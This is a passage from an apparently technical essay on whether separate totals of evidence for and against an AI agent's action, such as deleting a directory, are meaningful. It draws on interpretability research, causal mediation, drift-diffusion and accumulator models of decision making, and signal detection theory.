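The totals also depend on which actions the analyst compares. If a component raises the logits for "delete" and "ask" by 3 each, it contributes +3 to the raw "delete" logit but 0 to the difference between the two. Only differences between logits affect the choice, so the logit difference is the better measure when there are two options. With more options, the analyst has to choose which alternative to compare with deletion. A component that adds 2 to "delete", 3 to "ask" and nothing to "archive" counts against deleting rather than asking (−1)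 but for deleting rather than archiving (+2). Which comparison to include in an explanation depends on what the reader wants to know.

A logit difference can leave out how much each answer's logit changed, as a second experiment by Yavuz shows. Three small models answered two-step riddles, such as one with the intermediate step "Simba" and the final answer "Scar". In one intervention, Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the intermediate step, whose answer became the rival to the original one. The median effect was to raise the rival's logit by 4.1 and lower the original answer's by 3.7. In another, Yavuz set a different group of 12 neurons to zero, which raised the rival's logit by 2.7 and lowered the original answer's by 5.4. The medians add up to a shift of about 8 in both cases, so the logit difference hardly separates the two interventions. However, the first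 did more to support the rival, and the second did more to weaken the original answer.

### How many divisions there are to choose from

Premise 3 would be easy to reject if one way of dividing a language model clearly worked better than the rest. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with features learned by sparse autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B's choice between singular and plural verbs. About 200 neurons accounted for the choice almost perfectly, so the neuron-based explanation was about as compact as the feature-based one. The researchers got explanations about 100 times smaller when they measured the activations inside a feed-forward block, before its final matrix multiplication, than when they measured the block's output.

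When features are learned, the analyst must also choose how many to train. Ameisen and colleagues trained sets of between 300,000 and 10 million features for the same 18-layer model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) shows that features from a large set often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. In one case, a feature for "Einstein" decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If "Germany" counted against an answer that the other two supported, an analyst with the smaller set would report a conflict, while an analyst with the larger set might report a single positive number. The features learned can also vary with the random seed, as shown in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025).

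Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the best evidence against premise 3 in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that each internal representation is a weighted sum of at most K features from a fixed list, and that these features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that no other list can describe the same representations with fewer than K features per input, and that any shorter list needs at least 2K features for some inputs. If the assumptions hold, the model has its own natural units, and an analyst can be right or wrong about them.

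The theory also predicts that small autoencoders find the most common of these units and that larger ones find them too. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which convert text into vectors. About 70% of the features in the 4,000-feature autoencoders had a match in every larger autoencoder they tested, the largest of which had 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features.

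That is much more stability than talk of arbitrary features suggests. It may still be too little for gross totals, which add up every active feature, including those that do not persist. The result also concerns embedding models, and nobody knows how it carries over to the features that matter when an agent chooses an action.

Choosing a type of unit also doesn't settle which units are responsible. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough for an exhaustive search and found many different circuits that perfectly reproduced a network's behaviour, each with several valid interpretations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the same problem in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, though the different circuits there performed the same function.

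Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons in the riddle experiment. When copying the whole group switched the model's preference to the intermediate answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could often each switch it alone. This was true of 3 of 10 riddles in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. It seemed to happen more often when the model only slightly preferred the original answer, although Yavuz calls this finding exploratory.

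### Interference that looks like tension

Large opposed totals need not mean that anything in the input conflicts, even with well-chosen units. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, studied units in image classifiers. For a given unit, they multiplied each activation in an earlier layer by its gradient, and summed the positive and negative products separately. They then looked for "maximally tense" images, which both excite and inhibit the unit strongly and so leave it almost inactive.

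Some of these images are easy to understand. One unit detects curves with a particular orientation. It received strong excitation and strong inhibition from images that contained such a curve in one place and a curve with an opposing orientation in another. Here the two totals correspond to the two curves.

The trouble comes from superposition, a term from *Toy Models of Superposition* for the way networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The features have to share dimensions, so they interfere with each other. Suppose a feature for French text, which is unrelated to the decision, activates two hidden units equally, and the deletion score has weights of +4 and −4 on those units. French text then contributes both +4 and −4 to deletion, and the inhibitory weight serves to cancel the accidental excitation.

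Hamblin and colleagues produced this pattern in small networks trained to compute the absolute values of six numbers. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), two hidden units per number, or twelve in total, are enough to avoid interference. In the network with 12 units, each input excited its own output and had no effect on the others. In networks with 10, 8 and 6 units, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs.

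For comparison, the researchers trained networks on a task that requires real opposition. Exclusive or (XOR) is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. A network can compute it by subtracting the output of an "and" unit from that of an "or" unit. When both inputs are on, the "or" unit excites the output and the "and" unit cancels that excitation. This conflict looks the same as interference in the results of an attribution method. The researchers know which is which in a toy network because they chose the task, but they don't know in a full-sized model.

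Hamblin and colleagues found one clue that points to interference. Interference should affect many units at once, whereas a real conflict should be more specific. They took 20 random units from each layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 and measured how much the sets of images selected for different units overlapped. The sets of images that activated each unit most barely overlapped in any layer. The sets with the largest total attributions, positive and negative together, overlapped much more in deeper layers, as we would expect from interference.

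A similar check should work for agents. If a prompt produces equally large totals for deleting a directory, sending an email and a dozen other unrelated actions, interference is the more likely explanation. The check isn't conclusive, because a general reluctance to act would also show up across many actions.

Sparse features are meant to disentangle superposition, but they do not remove interference completely. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard interference as a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general. They studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid it, although features active on the same prompt can presumably still interfere with each other.

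### A pill that causes and prevents thrombosis

Philosophers of causation have argued since the 1970s about a case with the same structure as agent B. Birth control pills can cause blood clots (thrombosis). Pregnancy can cause them too, and the pill prevents pregnancy. For some women, the pill therefore reduces the overall risk of clots even though it can also cause them.

In the simplest version, the two routes add up. Let X be 1 if a woman takes the pill, M her chance of pregnancy and Y her risk of thrombosis:

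M = aX + other causes

Y = bM + cX + other causes

The route through pregnancy contributes a × b, the direct route contributes c, and the total effect is ab + c. With invented numbers, the pill might add 3 cases per 10,000 women directly and prevent 5 by preventing pregnancies, for a net effect of −2. For women who cannot become pregnant, only the direct effect of +3 remains. Pearl (2013) argues in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (first published in 2001) that the direct effect matters because it reflects a stable biological relationship, while the total effect varies with anything that affects a woman's chance of becoming pregnant.

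The contraceptive pill can cause thrombosis by one route and prevent it by another, by preventing pregnancy. Hitchcock (2003) argues in *Of Humean Bondage* that there is nothing left to disagree about once we distinguish the net effect from the effects along each route. Which one matters depends on the decision. A woman at high risk of pregnancy makes a mistake if she refuses the pill because it causes thrombosis, since her decision should depend on the net effect. But a manufacturer asked for a safer pill can't reply that its pill already prevents thrombosis. It can try to remove the harmful route and keep the contraceptive one, which Hitchcock notes manufacturers have since largely done.

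The routes are real, then, because someone can change one and leave the other alone. A woman can close the pregnancy route with another contraceptive, and a chemist can weaken the direct route with a new formula. Neither has to decide first how finely to divide the human body. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) defines routes this way, by intervening on separate parts of the cause. Its example is a nicotine-free cigarette, which would leave the smoker's blood pressure as it is in non-smokers but still deliver everything else in the smoke. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) traces this approach to work by Robins and Richardson from 2010.

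Real routes do not always have separate sizes, however. Suppose a user's message both urges an agent to delete a directory and makes it more cautious, and caution works only by damping an existing push. Let x be 1 if the push is present and m be 1 if the caution is present, with

score = 8x − 6xm

The message raises the score from 0 to 2. If we add the push first, it contributes +8 and the caution then contributes −6. If we add the caution first, it contributes 0 because it has nothing to damp, and the push then contributes +2. So the gross contributions are 8 and 6 in the first order, and 2 and 0 in the second. RevealCancel averages over the two orders, which gives 5 and 3.

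Weinberger shows in *Path-Specific Effects* that both orders give a valid decomposition of the total, and that the separate effects of two routes add up to the total only if the routes do not interact. Weinberger therefore advises treating the effect along a route as the difference a particular change would make if only that route transmitted it, rather than as the route's share of the total. On this reading, "+8" is a claim about the agent that can be true or false, namely that the message would raise the score by 8 if it did not also make the agent cautious.

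### Fixing the units in advance

The simplest reply to the objection is to choose the units, the baseline and the contrast before looking at the results. The Jordan decomposition is then unique, and the analyst can't choose a grouping that makes an agent look more or less conflicted. Totals for different prompts also become comparable. If N rises from 4 to 12 after a user adds a warning, the increase can't be due to a different choice of units.

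This makes the totals reproducible, but it does not make them facts about the model. A laboratory could choose a division that merges +5 with −4 and then miss the conflict every time. Neurons are a less arbitrary choice because the architecture applies a non-linear function to each one, and using them requires no approximation. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which can cause interference. Learned features are easier to interpret, but they belong to a substitute for the model. When Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest substitute for the 18-layer model on its own, its most likely next token matched the original's for only half of the test prompts. They add correction terms so that the outputs match exactly on the prompt under study, but warn that the mechanisms can still differ.

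### Moving one side at a time

The thrombosis case suggests a stricter standard, under which a split is accepted only if each side can be changed separately. For agent B, this would mean removing the reasons against deletion and checking that the score rises by about 12, then restoring them, removing the reasons for deletion and checking that the score falls by about 8. Without the reasons against deletion, agent B should delete the directory more than 99.9% of the time. A split that passes this test is more than an artefact of bookkeeping, since the units +101 and −100 don't correspond to anything that could be removed.

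It is hard to say which changes the test should allow. In the French-text example, switching off the hidden unit with the weight of −4 raises the deletion score by 4, so interference passes the test if analysts may switch off any hidden unit. It fails if the change has to be one that the input could produce, because French text always activates the two hidden units together. With XOR, by contrast, turning off one input removes the inhibition and leaves the excitation in place. Restricting the test to changes in the input helps, but it also rules out the internal interventions that researchers need when a drive has no identifiable source in the prompt.

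Besides triggering compensation elsewhere in the model, internal interventions can have unintended effects. In the riddle experiment, Yavuz found that copying activations from an unrelated riddle typically reduced the preference for the right answer by 85 to 92%. Much of the original effect could therefore have come from disrupting the right answer rather than supporting "Simba". A comparison with random neurons did not reveal this because changing those neurons never switched the preference.

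Interaction is also still a problem. In the same experiment, the effect of changing several neurons together was typically around 80% of the sum of their separate effects, so adding up separately measured contributions would overstate the combined effect by about a quarter. That error is tolerable for most purposes, but when the interaction is strong, as in the cautious agent above, the totals for and against are undefined until the analyst specifies what happens to the other side.

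### Comparing several divisions

An analyst can also compute the totals with neurons, with several sets of features and with whole components, and trust only what the results have in common. The totals will rarely agree, because finer divisions tend to produce larger ones. But merging units can never raise P or N, so a coarse division sets a minimum for every division that refines it. If a user's request contributes +8 as a whole and a note forbidding deletion contributes −12, P will be at least 8 and N at least 12 however the request and the note are subdivided, as long as the parts add up to the same contributions. A conflict between a few large, recognisable units is therefore more credible than one that appears only among thousands of small ones.

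The guarantee does not extend to divisions that cut across each other, as neurons and learned features do. For those, the analyst has to rely on the kind of matching Peng and colleagues did, and decide how much agreement is enough. Requiring every division to agree would be too strict, since merging all the units always makes the conflict disappear. Agreement can also come from a shared mistake. Two sets of features trained on the same activations may pick up the same interference, and any number of divisions can agree on a conflict that exists only relative to the baseline they all use.

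## What drift-diffusion models say about the difference and the sum of evidence

A single decision by a language model depends only on the net evidence, which makes it hard to show that the gross totals matter. Psychologists who study human decisions can also measure how long people take to decide, which depends on how the evidence builds up. Since the 1970s they have used the drift-diffusion model to explain choices and response times together. The model keeps one running total, in which evidence for and against cancels. But two decisions with the same net evidence can differ in speed and accuracy when the amounts on each side differ, and the net alone can't explain why.

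### How the drift-diffusion model works

Consider a pedestrian who has to choose between crossing in front of an approaching car and waiting. In *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of such models in traffic research, Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues describe the parts of the process:

1. The running total begins at a starting point. Halfway between the two boundaries means no initial preference, while a start closer to "cross" makes crossing faster and more likely.
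2. The total then moves at the drift rate, the average speed and direction in which evidence accumulates. A long gap in the traffic produces a drift towards "cross", and a short one a drift towards "wait".
3. Random noise pushes the total up or down at every moment, so the same gap can lead to different choices on different days.
4. The pedestrian decides when the total reaches one of the boundaries. Which boundary it reaches determines the choice, and when it gets there determines the decision time.
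5. The response time is the decision time plus a further amount for seeing the car and starting to move.

In a short interval dt, the total changes by v·dt + σ·dW, where v is the drift rate, σ is the size of the noise, and dW is a random step with mean 0 and variance dt. If the boundaries are at +a and −a and the total starts at 0, then

P(cross) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av/σ²))

This is the softmax curve for two options, with 2av/σ² in place of the logit difference. Moving the boundaries apart makes decisions slower and more accurate, and more noise brings the probability closer to 50%.

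*Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions* (Ratcliff and Rouder, 1998) used the model to explain people's error rates in four perceptual tasks and how long their correct and wrong answers took. The simplest version predicts that errors take as long as correct answers, which is false for people. Researchers therefore usually let the drift rate and starting point vary from trial to trial.

### The case for keeping only the difference

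Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and someone must infer from a series of tosses whether that side is heads or tails. A head is 1.5 times as likely if the coin favours heads as if it favours tails, and the reverse is true of a tail. Because the tosses are independent, each head adds ln 1.5 to the total log-likelihood ratio and each tail subtracts ln 1.5. Ten heads and 14 tails give a total of −4 ln 1.5, and so do four tails with no heads. If the two hypotheses were equally likely at the start, the probability that the coin favours heads is 16.5% in both cases.

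The total is a sufficient statistic, which means the tosses contain no other information about which hypothesis is true. Replacing "−4" with "10 for and 14 against" would add nothing useful to a report on this coin.

The statistician Abraham Wald used the total in his sequential probability ratio test, which collects observations until the total crosses an upper or a lower threshold and then accepts the corresponding hypothesis. For a choice between two simple hypotheses, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, so keeping only the net is the best possible way to decide. With this coin, stopping when one side leads by 8 gives the wrong answer 3.8% of the time and takes 37 tosses on average. Fixing the number of tosses in advance would require about 75 for the same error rate. Shvartsman, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Normative Theory of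 Decision Making From Multiple Stimuli* that the test becomes the drift-diffusion model when the observations are very small and very frequent.

However, the argument applies to log-likelihood ratios, and a difference in counts isn't always one. Suppose the coin favours either heads or tails, with a bias of either 60% or 90%, and all four possibilities are equally likely at the start. After four tails and no heads, the chance that it favours heads is 3.2%. After 10 heads and 14 tails, the chance is 16.5%, because such a mixed record practically rules out a 90% bias. The difference in counts is −4 both times, so the total number of tosses matters too. Contributions to a logit may not be log-likelihood ratios either.

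Shvartsman and colleagues point out that most real decisions don't meet the conditions of Wald's test. There may be more than two hypotheses, the situation may change, or the reliability of the evidence may be unknown. In these cases, a threshold on the running total can be anything from nearly optimal to arbitrarily poor.

Shvartsman and colleagues also study tasks in which the right response depends on whether two stimuli match. An agent would face such a task if it were allowed to delete a directory only if the person asking owned it. A clue that the directory belongs to Alice counts for deletion if Alice is asking and against it if Bob is, so the agent can't count the clue for or against deletion until it knows who is asking. The model keeps a probability for each of the four combinations of stimuli, which takes three independent numbers, and uses these to calculate a single ratio for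 the two responses. That ratio is enough to make the decision, but the model needs all three numbers to keep track of the evidence beforehand.

### What the sum adds

Evidence often comes in separate pieces. In *Spiking Neural Models for Decision-Making Tasks with Learning*, Jaffard, Mezzadri and colleagues (2025) examine a model that counts pieces arriving at random at a constant average rate. Over one unit of time, the mean and variance of this count both equal the rate. They prove that a diffusion process with the same property produces similar choices and response times.

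Now let a running total go up by 1 for each piece of evidence in favour of acting, at rate p, and down by 1 for each piece against, at rate n. The drift is p − n. The variance is p + n, because the variances of independent quantities add up even when one quantity is subtracted from the other. With boundaries at +10 and −10 and a start at 0, the chance of acting is

P(act) = 1 / (1 + (n/p)^10)

| Rate for (p) | Rate against (n) | Drift | Variance | Chance of acting | Average time to decide |
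|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 | 0.002% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 12 | −2 | 22 | 13.9% | 3.6 |
| 100 | 102 | −2 | 202 | 45.1% | 0.5 |

The net rate is −2 in every row. As the sum grows, the decision gets faster and comes closer to a coin flip.

The diffusion formula gives nearly the same probabilities, with 20(p − n)/(p + n) in place of the logit difference. The probability of the action therefore depends on the difference between p and n divided by their sum, whereas softmax uses only the difference. Adding 90 to both rates raises the probability from 13.9% to 45.1% but would not change a softmax choice. Multiplying both rates by 10, to 100 and 120, leaves the probability at 13.9% and cuts the decision time to a tenth. In softmax, the same multiplication would change the logit difference from −2 to −20 and reduce the action's probability almost to zero.

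This is consistent with Wald. If the rates are 100 and 102 and the decider only has to tell which side has the higher one, each piece of evidence has a log-likelihood ratio of ln 1.02, or about 0.02. With rates of 10 and 12, it would be ln 1.2, or 0.18. A decider who knew that the smaller value applied could move the boundaries out to +92 and −92. That would bring the chance of acting back to 13.9%, but the decision would take about 33 units of time. The sum determines how much each piece should count, so a decider who nets the pieces without knowing the sum can't set the boundaries correctly.

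The variance is p + n only if the two sides fluctuate independently. When a burst of evidence for acting always coincides with an equal burst against it, the two cancel and the running total doesn't move. The French text that contributes +4 and −4 through two hidden units is an example, and it would add 8 to the gross contributions without making the decision less predictable.

### Where the argument applies to a language model

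A forward pass, the single run of a language model that produces the logits for one token, has no such noise. The same text produces the same logits, apart from tiny rounding differences. The only randomness comes from sampling a token from the logits, so on a given prompt agents B (+8 and −12) and C (0 and −4) are still equally likely to delete the directory.

The variance argument therefore applies here only where contributions vary across prompts, tokens or the steps of a task. If each of these totals varied independently between prompts, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of a quarter of its size, agent B would delete the directory about 16% of the time on average, compared with 2.8% for agent C. Over ten separate prompts, the chance of at least one deletion would be 82% for agent B and 25% for agent C.

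This result depends on the assumption that larger totals vary more. If the net varied by the same amount for both agents, they would be equally unpredictable, and the gross totals would again not matter. Researchers could check the assumption by measuring the totals over many versions of a prompt, but measuring the spread of the net itself would be more direct.

### Races and leaky competition

In a race model, each option has its own accumulator with its own boundary, and the first accumulator to reach its boundary determines the choice. The model doesn't calculate the difference in evidence between options. Evidence for waiting doesn't slow the accumulator for crossing, but it makes the accumulator for waiting more likely to finish first.

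The leaky competing accumulator model, or LCA, lies between a race and a drift-diffusion model. Each accumulator loses part of its content over time and inhibits the other. If y₁ and y₂ are the two levels and I₁ and I₂ the inputs, then, leaving out noise, the levels change at these rates:

y₁: I₁ − k·y₁ − β·y₂

y₂: I₂ − k·y₂ − β·y₁

Here k is the leak and β the strength of inhibition. Adding and subtracting the two lines gives the behaviour of the sum S and the difference D:

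S: (I₁ + I₂) − (k + β)·S

D: (I₁ − I₂) − (k − β)·D

When the leak equals the inhibition, the last term for D disappears, leaving an ordinary drift-diffusion process with drift I₁ − I₂. The sum rises quickly and levels off at (I₁ + I₂)/(k + β).

The sum still affects the decision because each accumulator has to reach its own boundary, and y₁ is half of S + D, where S is the sum of the two accumulators and D is their difference. If leak and inhibition are both 1 and the boundary is 9, inputs of 12 and 8 make the sum level off at 10, and the first accumulator then needs a lead of 8 to win. With inputs of 16 and 12, the sum levels off at 14 and the first accumulator needs a lead of only 4. For this reason, *Single-trial dynamics explain magnitude sensitive decision making* describes the LCA as roughly a drift-diffusion model whose boundaries depend on the strength of both inputs.

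### Brighter patches and faster choices

These models make different predictions about what happens when both options get stronger. Teodorescu, Moran and Usher (2015), in *Absolutely relative or relatively absolute*, asked people to choose the brighter of two flickering grey patches. On some trials, both patches were brighter than usual, but either the difference or the ratio between their brightness levels was unchanged. In the second experiment, every trial began with a tenth of a second at the usual brightness, so a brighter start could not explain the results.

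| Condition | Average brightness | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual brightness | 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.95 s, 86% correct | 1.00 s, 88% correct |
| Brighter, same difference | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.87 s, 77% correct | 0.91 s, 81% correct |
| Brighter, same ratio | 0.6 and 0.45 | 0.83 s, 86% correct | 0.86 s, 88% correct |

A drift-diffusion model with constant noise predicts that speed and accuracy will stay the same when two patches brighten by the same amount, because the difference between them hasn't changed. But people became faster and less accurate. Allowing for the eye's weaker response to differences between bright patches makes the prediction worse, because the smaller perceived difference should have slowed people down. A model based only on ratios also fails, because people sped up when the ratio stayed the same.

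The results don't fit an independent race either. The brighter patch averaged 0.6 in both brighter conditions, so raising the other patch from 0.45 to 0.5 should not have slowed decisions. It did, which suggests that the options compete. Teodorescu and Usher (2013) had found similar slowing in *Disentangling Decision Models*, which compared five models with different kinds of competition.

Each experiment had only seven usable participants, though each completed 1,200 trials, and other data support the same conclusion. Bose, Pirrone and colleagues (2020) report in *Comparison of magnitude-sensitive sequential sampling models in a simulation-based study* that humans and monkeys choose faster between two equal options when both are stronger, even though the difference is still zero. *Sensitivity of reaction time to the magnitude of rewards* describes a similar effect in choices between rewards.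 This may be sensible, since someone with two good options loses more by waiting than by picking the slightly worse one.

Two models fit the brightness data about equally well. One is a drift-diffusion model in which noise increases with brightness. In its best fit, decisions depended only on the difference between the inputs, and the noise alone accounted for the effect of overall brightness. The other is the leaky competing accumulator (LCA), which fit best with almost no brightness-dependent noise. The experiments show that the strength of both inputs affects decisions, but not whether it does so through noise or through competition.

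Teodorescu and colleagues also cast doubt on one detail of the variance argument. A model in which the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the input, as it does when evidence arrives in random pieces, fitted less well than one in which the standard deviation grows in proportion to the input. If that is right, the variance depends on the squares of the two inputs, and the sum p + n understates how fast it grows.

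Ratcliff, Voskuilen and Teodorescu (2018), in *Modeling 2-alternative forced-choice tasks*, favour the variability explanation. A standard diffusion model in which only the drift rate changed could not fit their data, but it could once they let either the noise within a trial or the variation in drift rate between trials change with the strength of the stimuli. They lean towards the variation between trials for theoretical reasons. The LCA performed less well in their comparison.

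To investigate the disagreement, Bose and colleagues simulated data from five models and fitted each model to the data from the others. The leaky competing accumulator (LCA) fitted data from the diffusion models better than those models fitted data from the LCA. A good fit by the LCA is therefore weak evidence that people decide in the way it describes.

Independent evidence supports the idea that drift rate varies between trials. *Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability* cites experiments in which people saw the same stimulus twice, many trials apart, and performed somewhat differently each time, perhaps because their attention had shifted. A language model that receives the same text twice lacks that source of variability. The experiments also compare support for one option with support for another, whereas a reason against deleting a directory is not always a reason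 for any particular alternative.

### Go and NoGo learning

Besides variability, another reason to keep two numbers is that they can be scaled by different amounts. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help select actions through a Go pathway that promotes them and a NoGo pathway that suppresses them. Dopamine excites the Go pathway and inhibits the NoGo pathway. In 2014, Anne Collins and Michael Frank modeled this arrangement in Opponent Actor Learning (OpAL).

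OpAL gives each action a Go weight G and a NoGo weight N, both of which start at 1. After each outcome, the model calculates a prediction error δ, the reward received minus the reward expected, and updates the weights with a learning rate α:

G becomes G + α·G·δ

N becomes N − α·N·δ

An outcome that is better than expected strengthens Go and weakens NoGo, and a worse one does the reverse. The action's score is β_G·G − β_N·N, and a softmax over the scores makes the choice. Dopamine present at the time of the choice raises β_G and lowers β_N. If β_G is β(1 + ρ) and β_N is β(1 − ρ), where ρ increases with dopamine, the score becomes

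β·[(G − N) + ρ·(G + N)]

The difference between the weights sets the score at the neutral dopamine level, where ρ is 0, and their sum determines how much the score changes with dopamine. Suppose β = 1, and one action has weights of 0.9 for and 1.1 against, while another has 0.1 for and 0.3 against. Both score −0.2 at ρ = 0. At ρ = 0.5 the first scores 0.8 and the second 0, and at ρ = −0.5 they score −1.2 and −0.4. A learner that stored only −0.2 for each action could not reproduce this pattern.

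However, the sum doesn't measure how much evidence the learner has seen, because conflicting evidence can shrink it. With a learning rate of 0.1, thirty errors of +1 and thirty of −1 multiply each weight by 0.99 thirty times, reducing both from 1 to 0.74. An action with a long and mixed history therefore has a smaller sum than one the learner has never tried, and dopamine affects it less. A count of the evidence for and against would instead grow with experience. OpAL gives a good reason to keep separate totals wherever something scales the two sides separately, but no reason to expect conflicting experience to produce large totals on both sides. For an AI agent, the equivalent of dopamine would be a change that strengthened reasons for acting in general or weakened reasons against it, and we can't learn from OpAL whether ordinary prompt changes do that.

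### Whether language models accumulate evidence

All of these models assume that evidence builds up over time. *Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) tested this assumption in seven open-weight language models with a task adapted from perception research. The language models received one letter per turn, usually 40 letters, and then had to say which of two target letters had appeared more often. Keeping a running difference between the two counts is enough to solve the task perfectly.

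When the models had to answer immediately, they did about as badly as an uninformed guess, and often worse. The researchers estimated that the last few letters in the sequence had by far the most influence on the answer and the middle had little. When the models could reason in text first, each position's influence was nearly equal. In the reasoning that Xue and colleagues inspected, the models went back over the letters and wrote out the counts, which suggests that they built the total at that point rather than reading out one they already had.

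Two of the conditions allow a rough test of whether the sum matters, because one letter leads by 2 both in a sequence of 20 with a 10% imbalance and in a sequence of 40 with a 5% imbalance. The immediate answers assigned less probability to the right letter in the longer sequence, as expected from the variance argument. But they also got worse when the sequence grew from 20 letters to 60 at a constant 10% imbalance, although the lead tripled from 2 to 6. If each letter added independent noise, the total noise would grow by a factor of only about 1.7, so a noisy accumulator should have done better on the longer sequence. The immediate answers therefore match neither a perfect counter nor a simple noisy one.

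Xue and colleagues caution that influence measured in this way does not estimate an internal accumulator. They did not check whether the models' activations contained a running count that did not affect the answer. That is a real possibility, because earlier work they mention describes a deployed model that tracks the number of characters in a line to predict where the line will break.

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) used a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and the player samples buttons for 2 to 15 rounds before naming the biased one. They fitted a model of memory with a parameter that is zero if the player accumulates evidence perfectly, positive if the player forgets early evidence, and negative if early evidence dominates. Extended reasoning generally moved this parameter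 closer to zero. Given the evidence after 15 rounds, the button GPT-5 named had on average a 52% chance of being the biased one without extended reasoning and an 80% chance with it.

This behaviour is consistent with accumulation, but many internal processes could produce it. For one game, Guiomar and colleagues compared the fitted memory with the activations of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When the evidence shifted from favouring one button to favouring another, the activations moved from the region associated with the first button to the region associated with the second with more reasoning, but stayed in the first region with less. This is a correlation in a single example. Their memory model also adds up changes in log probability, so it combines evidence for and against into a net total by design and can't show whether a language model keeps separate totals.

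Reasoning on mathematics problems looks less like gradual accumulation. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's confidence by cutting off its reasoning after each sentence and making it answer immediately. In 3,119 pieces of reasoning by gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence between consecutive sentences was typically 4.6 times the second largest. A steady build-up would have produced several rises of similar size.

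The jump isn't just a product of how Scalena and colleagues measured confidence. When they altered 20% of the numbers in the reasoning up to and including the jump, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the jump, it kept its answer in 95% of runs, even though the later text often contained apparent doubts and rechecking. Accumulation could still produce a jump, because the sentence that completes a calculation may add more evidence than all the others together. The researchers also left out problems that the model could solve without reasoning and those where reasoning added little confidence, which probably favours large jumps.

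The clearest sign of an internal accumulator comes from much smaller networks. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) studies transformers that infer a hidden cause from the observations it produces. One direction in the residual stream encodes which way the evidence points but not how much of it there is. The network multiplies this direction by the number of observations, so two agreeing observations produce about twice the log-odds of one. Part of the increase comes from the final normalisation step, which divides by a smaller number after two observations because the vector is smaller. An attribution method that treats this divisor as fixed would miss that part.

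The network computes the net evidence that Wald's test requires by multiplying two separate quantities, the average direction of the evidence and the number of observations. The number of observations is a kind of sum. Two observations that disagree would give the same net of zero as no observations, but a researcher could in principle tell the two cases apart by looking inside the network.

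## Weak evidence, counter-evidence and a strict criterion in signal detection theory

An agent that leaves a directory alone may have little reason to delete it, have a strong reason not to, or require a lot of evidence before deleting anything. Gross contributions should distinguish weak reasons for an action from strong reasons against it, but an agent that requires a lot of evidence can look like either case. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s to study how people detect faint signals, separately measures how well a decider distinguishes between cases and how readily it responds. The theory does not model how evidence builds up over time, and applying it requires only the decider's choices in cases with known right answers.

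### Hits, false alarms, sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a coding agent goes through 1,000 directories that it should delete and 1,000 that it should keep. A hit is deleting a directory that it should delete, and a false alarm is deleting one that it should keep. Signal detection theory assumes that each directory provides some amount of evidence for deletion, and that the agent deletes the directory if this evidence exceeds a threshold. In the simplest version, the evidence is normally distributed in each group, with the same spread but a higher mean for the directories that the agent should delete.

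The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate FA then give the sensitivity d' and the criterion c:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.023) is about −2. Sensitivity is the distance between the two means. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies above their midpoint, so a positive c means the agent is biased against acting.

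If an agent deletes 840 of the 1,000 directories that should be deleted and 160 of the 1,000 that should be kept, then H = 0.84 and FA = 0.16, so d' is about 2 and c is about 0. A more reluctant agent deletes 500 of the first group and 23 of the second, so H = 0.50 and FA = 0.023. Its d' is also about 2, but its c is about 1. This means it distinguishes between the two groups equally well but requires one more standard deviation of evidence before it deletes a directory.

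Agents with different problems can have the same accuracy. The reluctant agent is right 74% of the time, and so is an equally sensitive but overeager agent with a c of −1. An agent with a c of 0 and a d' of only 1.28 also scores 74%. Making these agents more willing to act would help the first, harm the second and not help the third.

Reluctance to delete can be reasonable. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes the criterion as something a person can adjust to the payoffs. If the two kinds of directory are equally common, the best criterion c is ln(r)/d', where r is the harm from a wrong deletion divided by the harm from a missed one. With a d' of 2, a c of 1 is best when a wrong deletion is about 7.4 times as harmful as a missed one.

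### Different causes, same behaviour

Suppose the evidence is the net of the excitatory and inhibitory contributions, with a mean of 2 for directories that should go and 0 for those that should stay. The threshold is 1. The table shows the effects of one-unit changes.

| Change | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Weaker reasons for deleting, only where the directory should go | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 |
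| Stronger reasons against deleting, only where it should stay | 84% | 2.3% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Weaker reasons for deleting everywhere | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Stronger reasons against deleting everywhere | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Higher threshold | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 |

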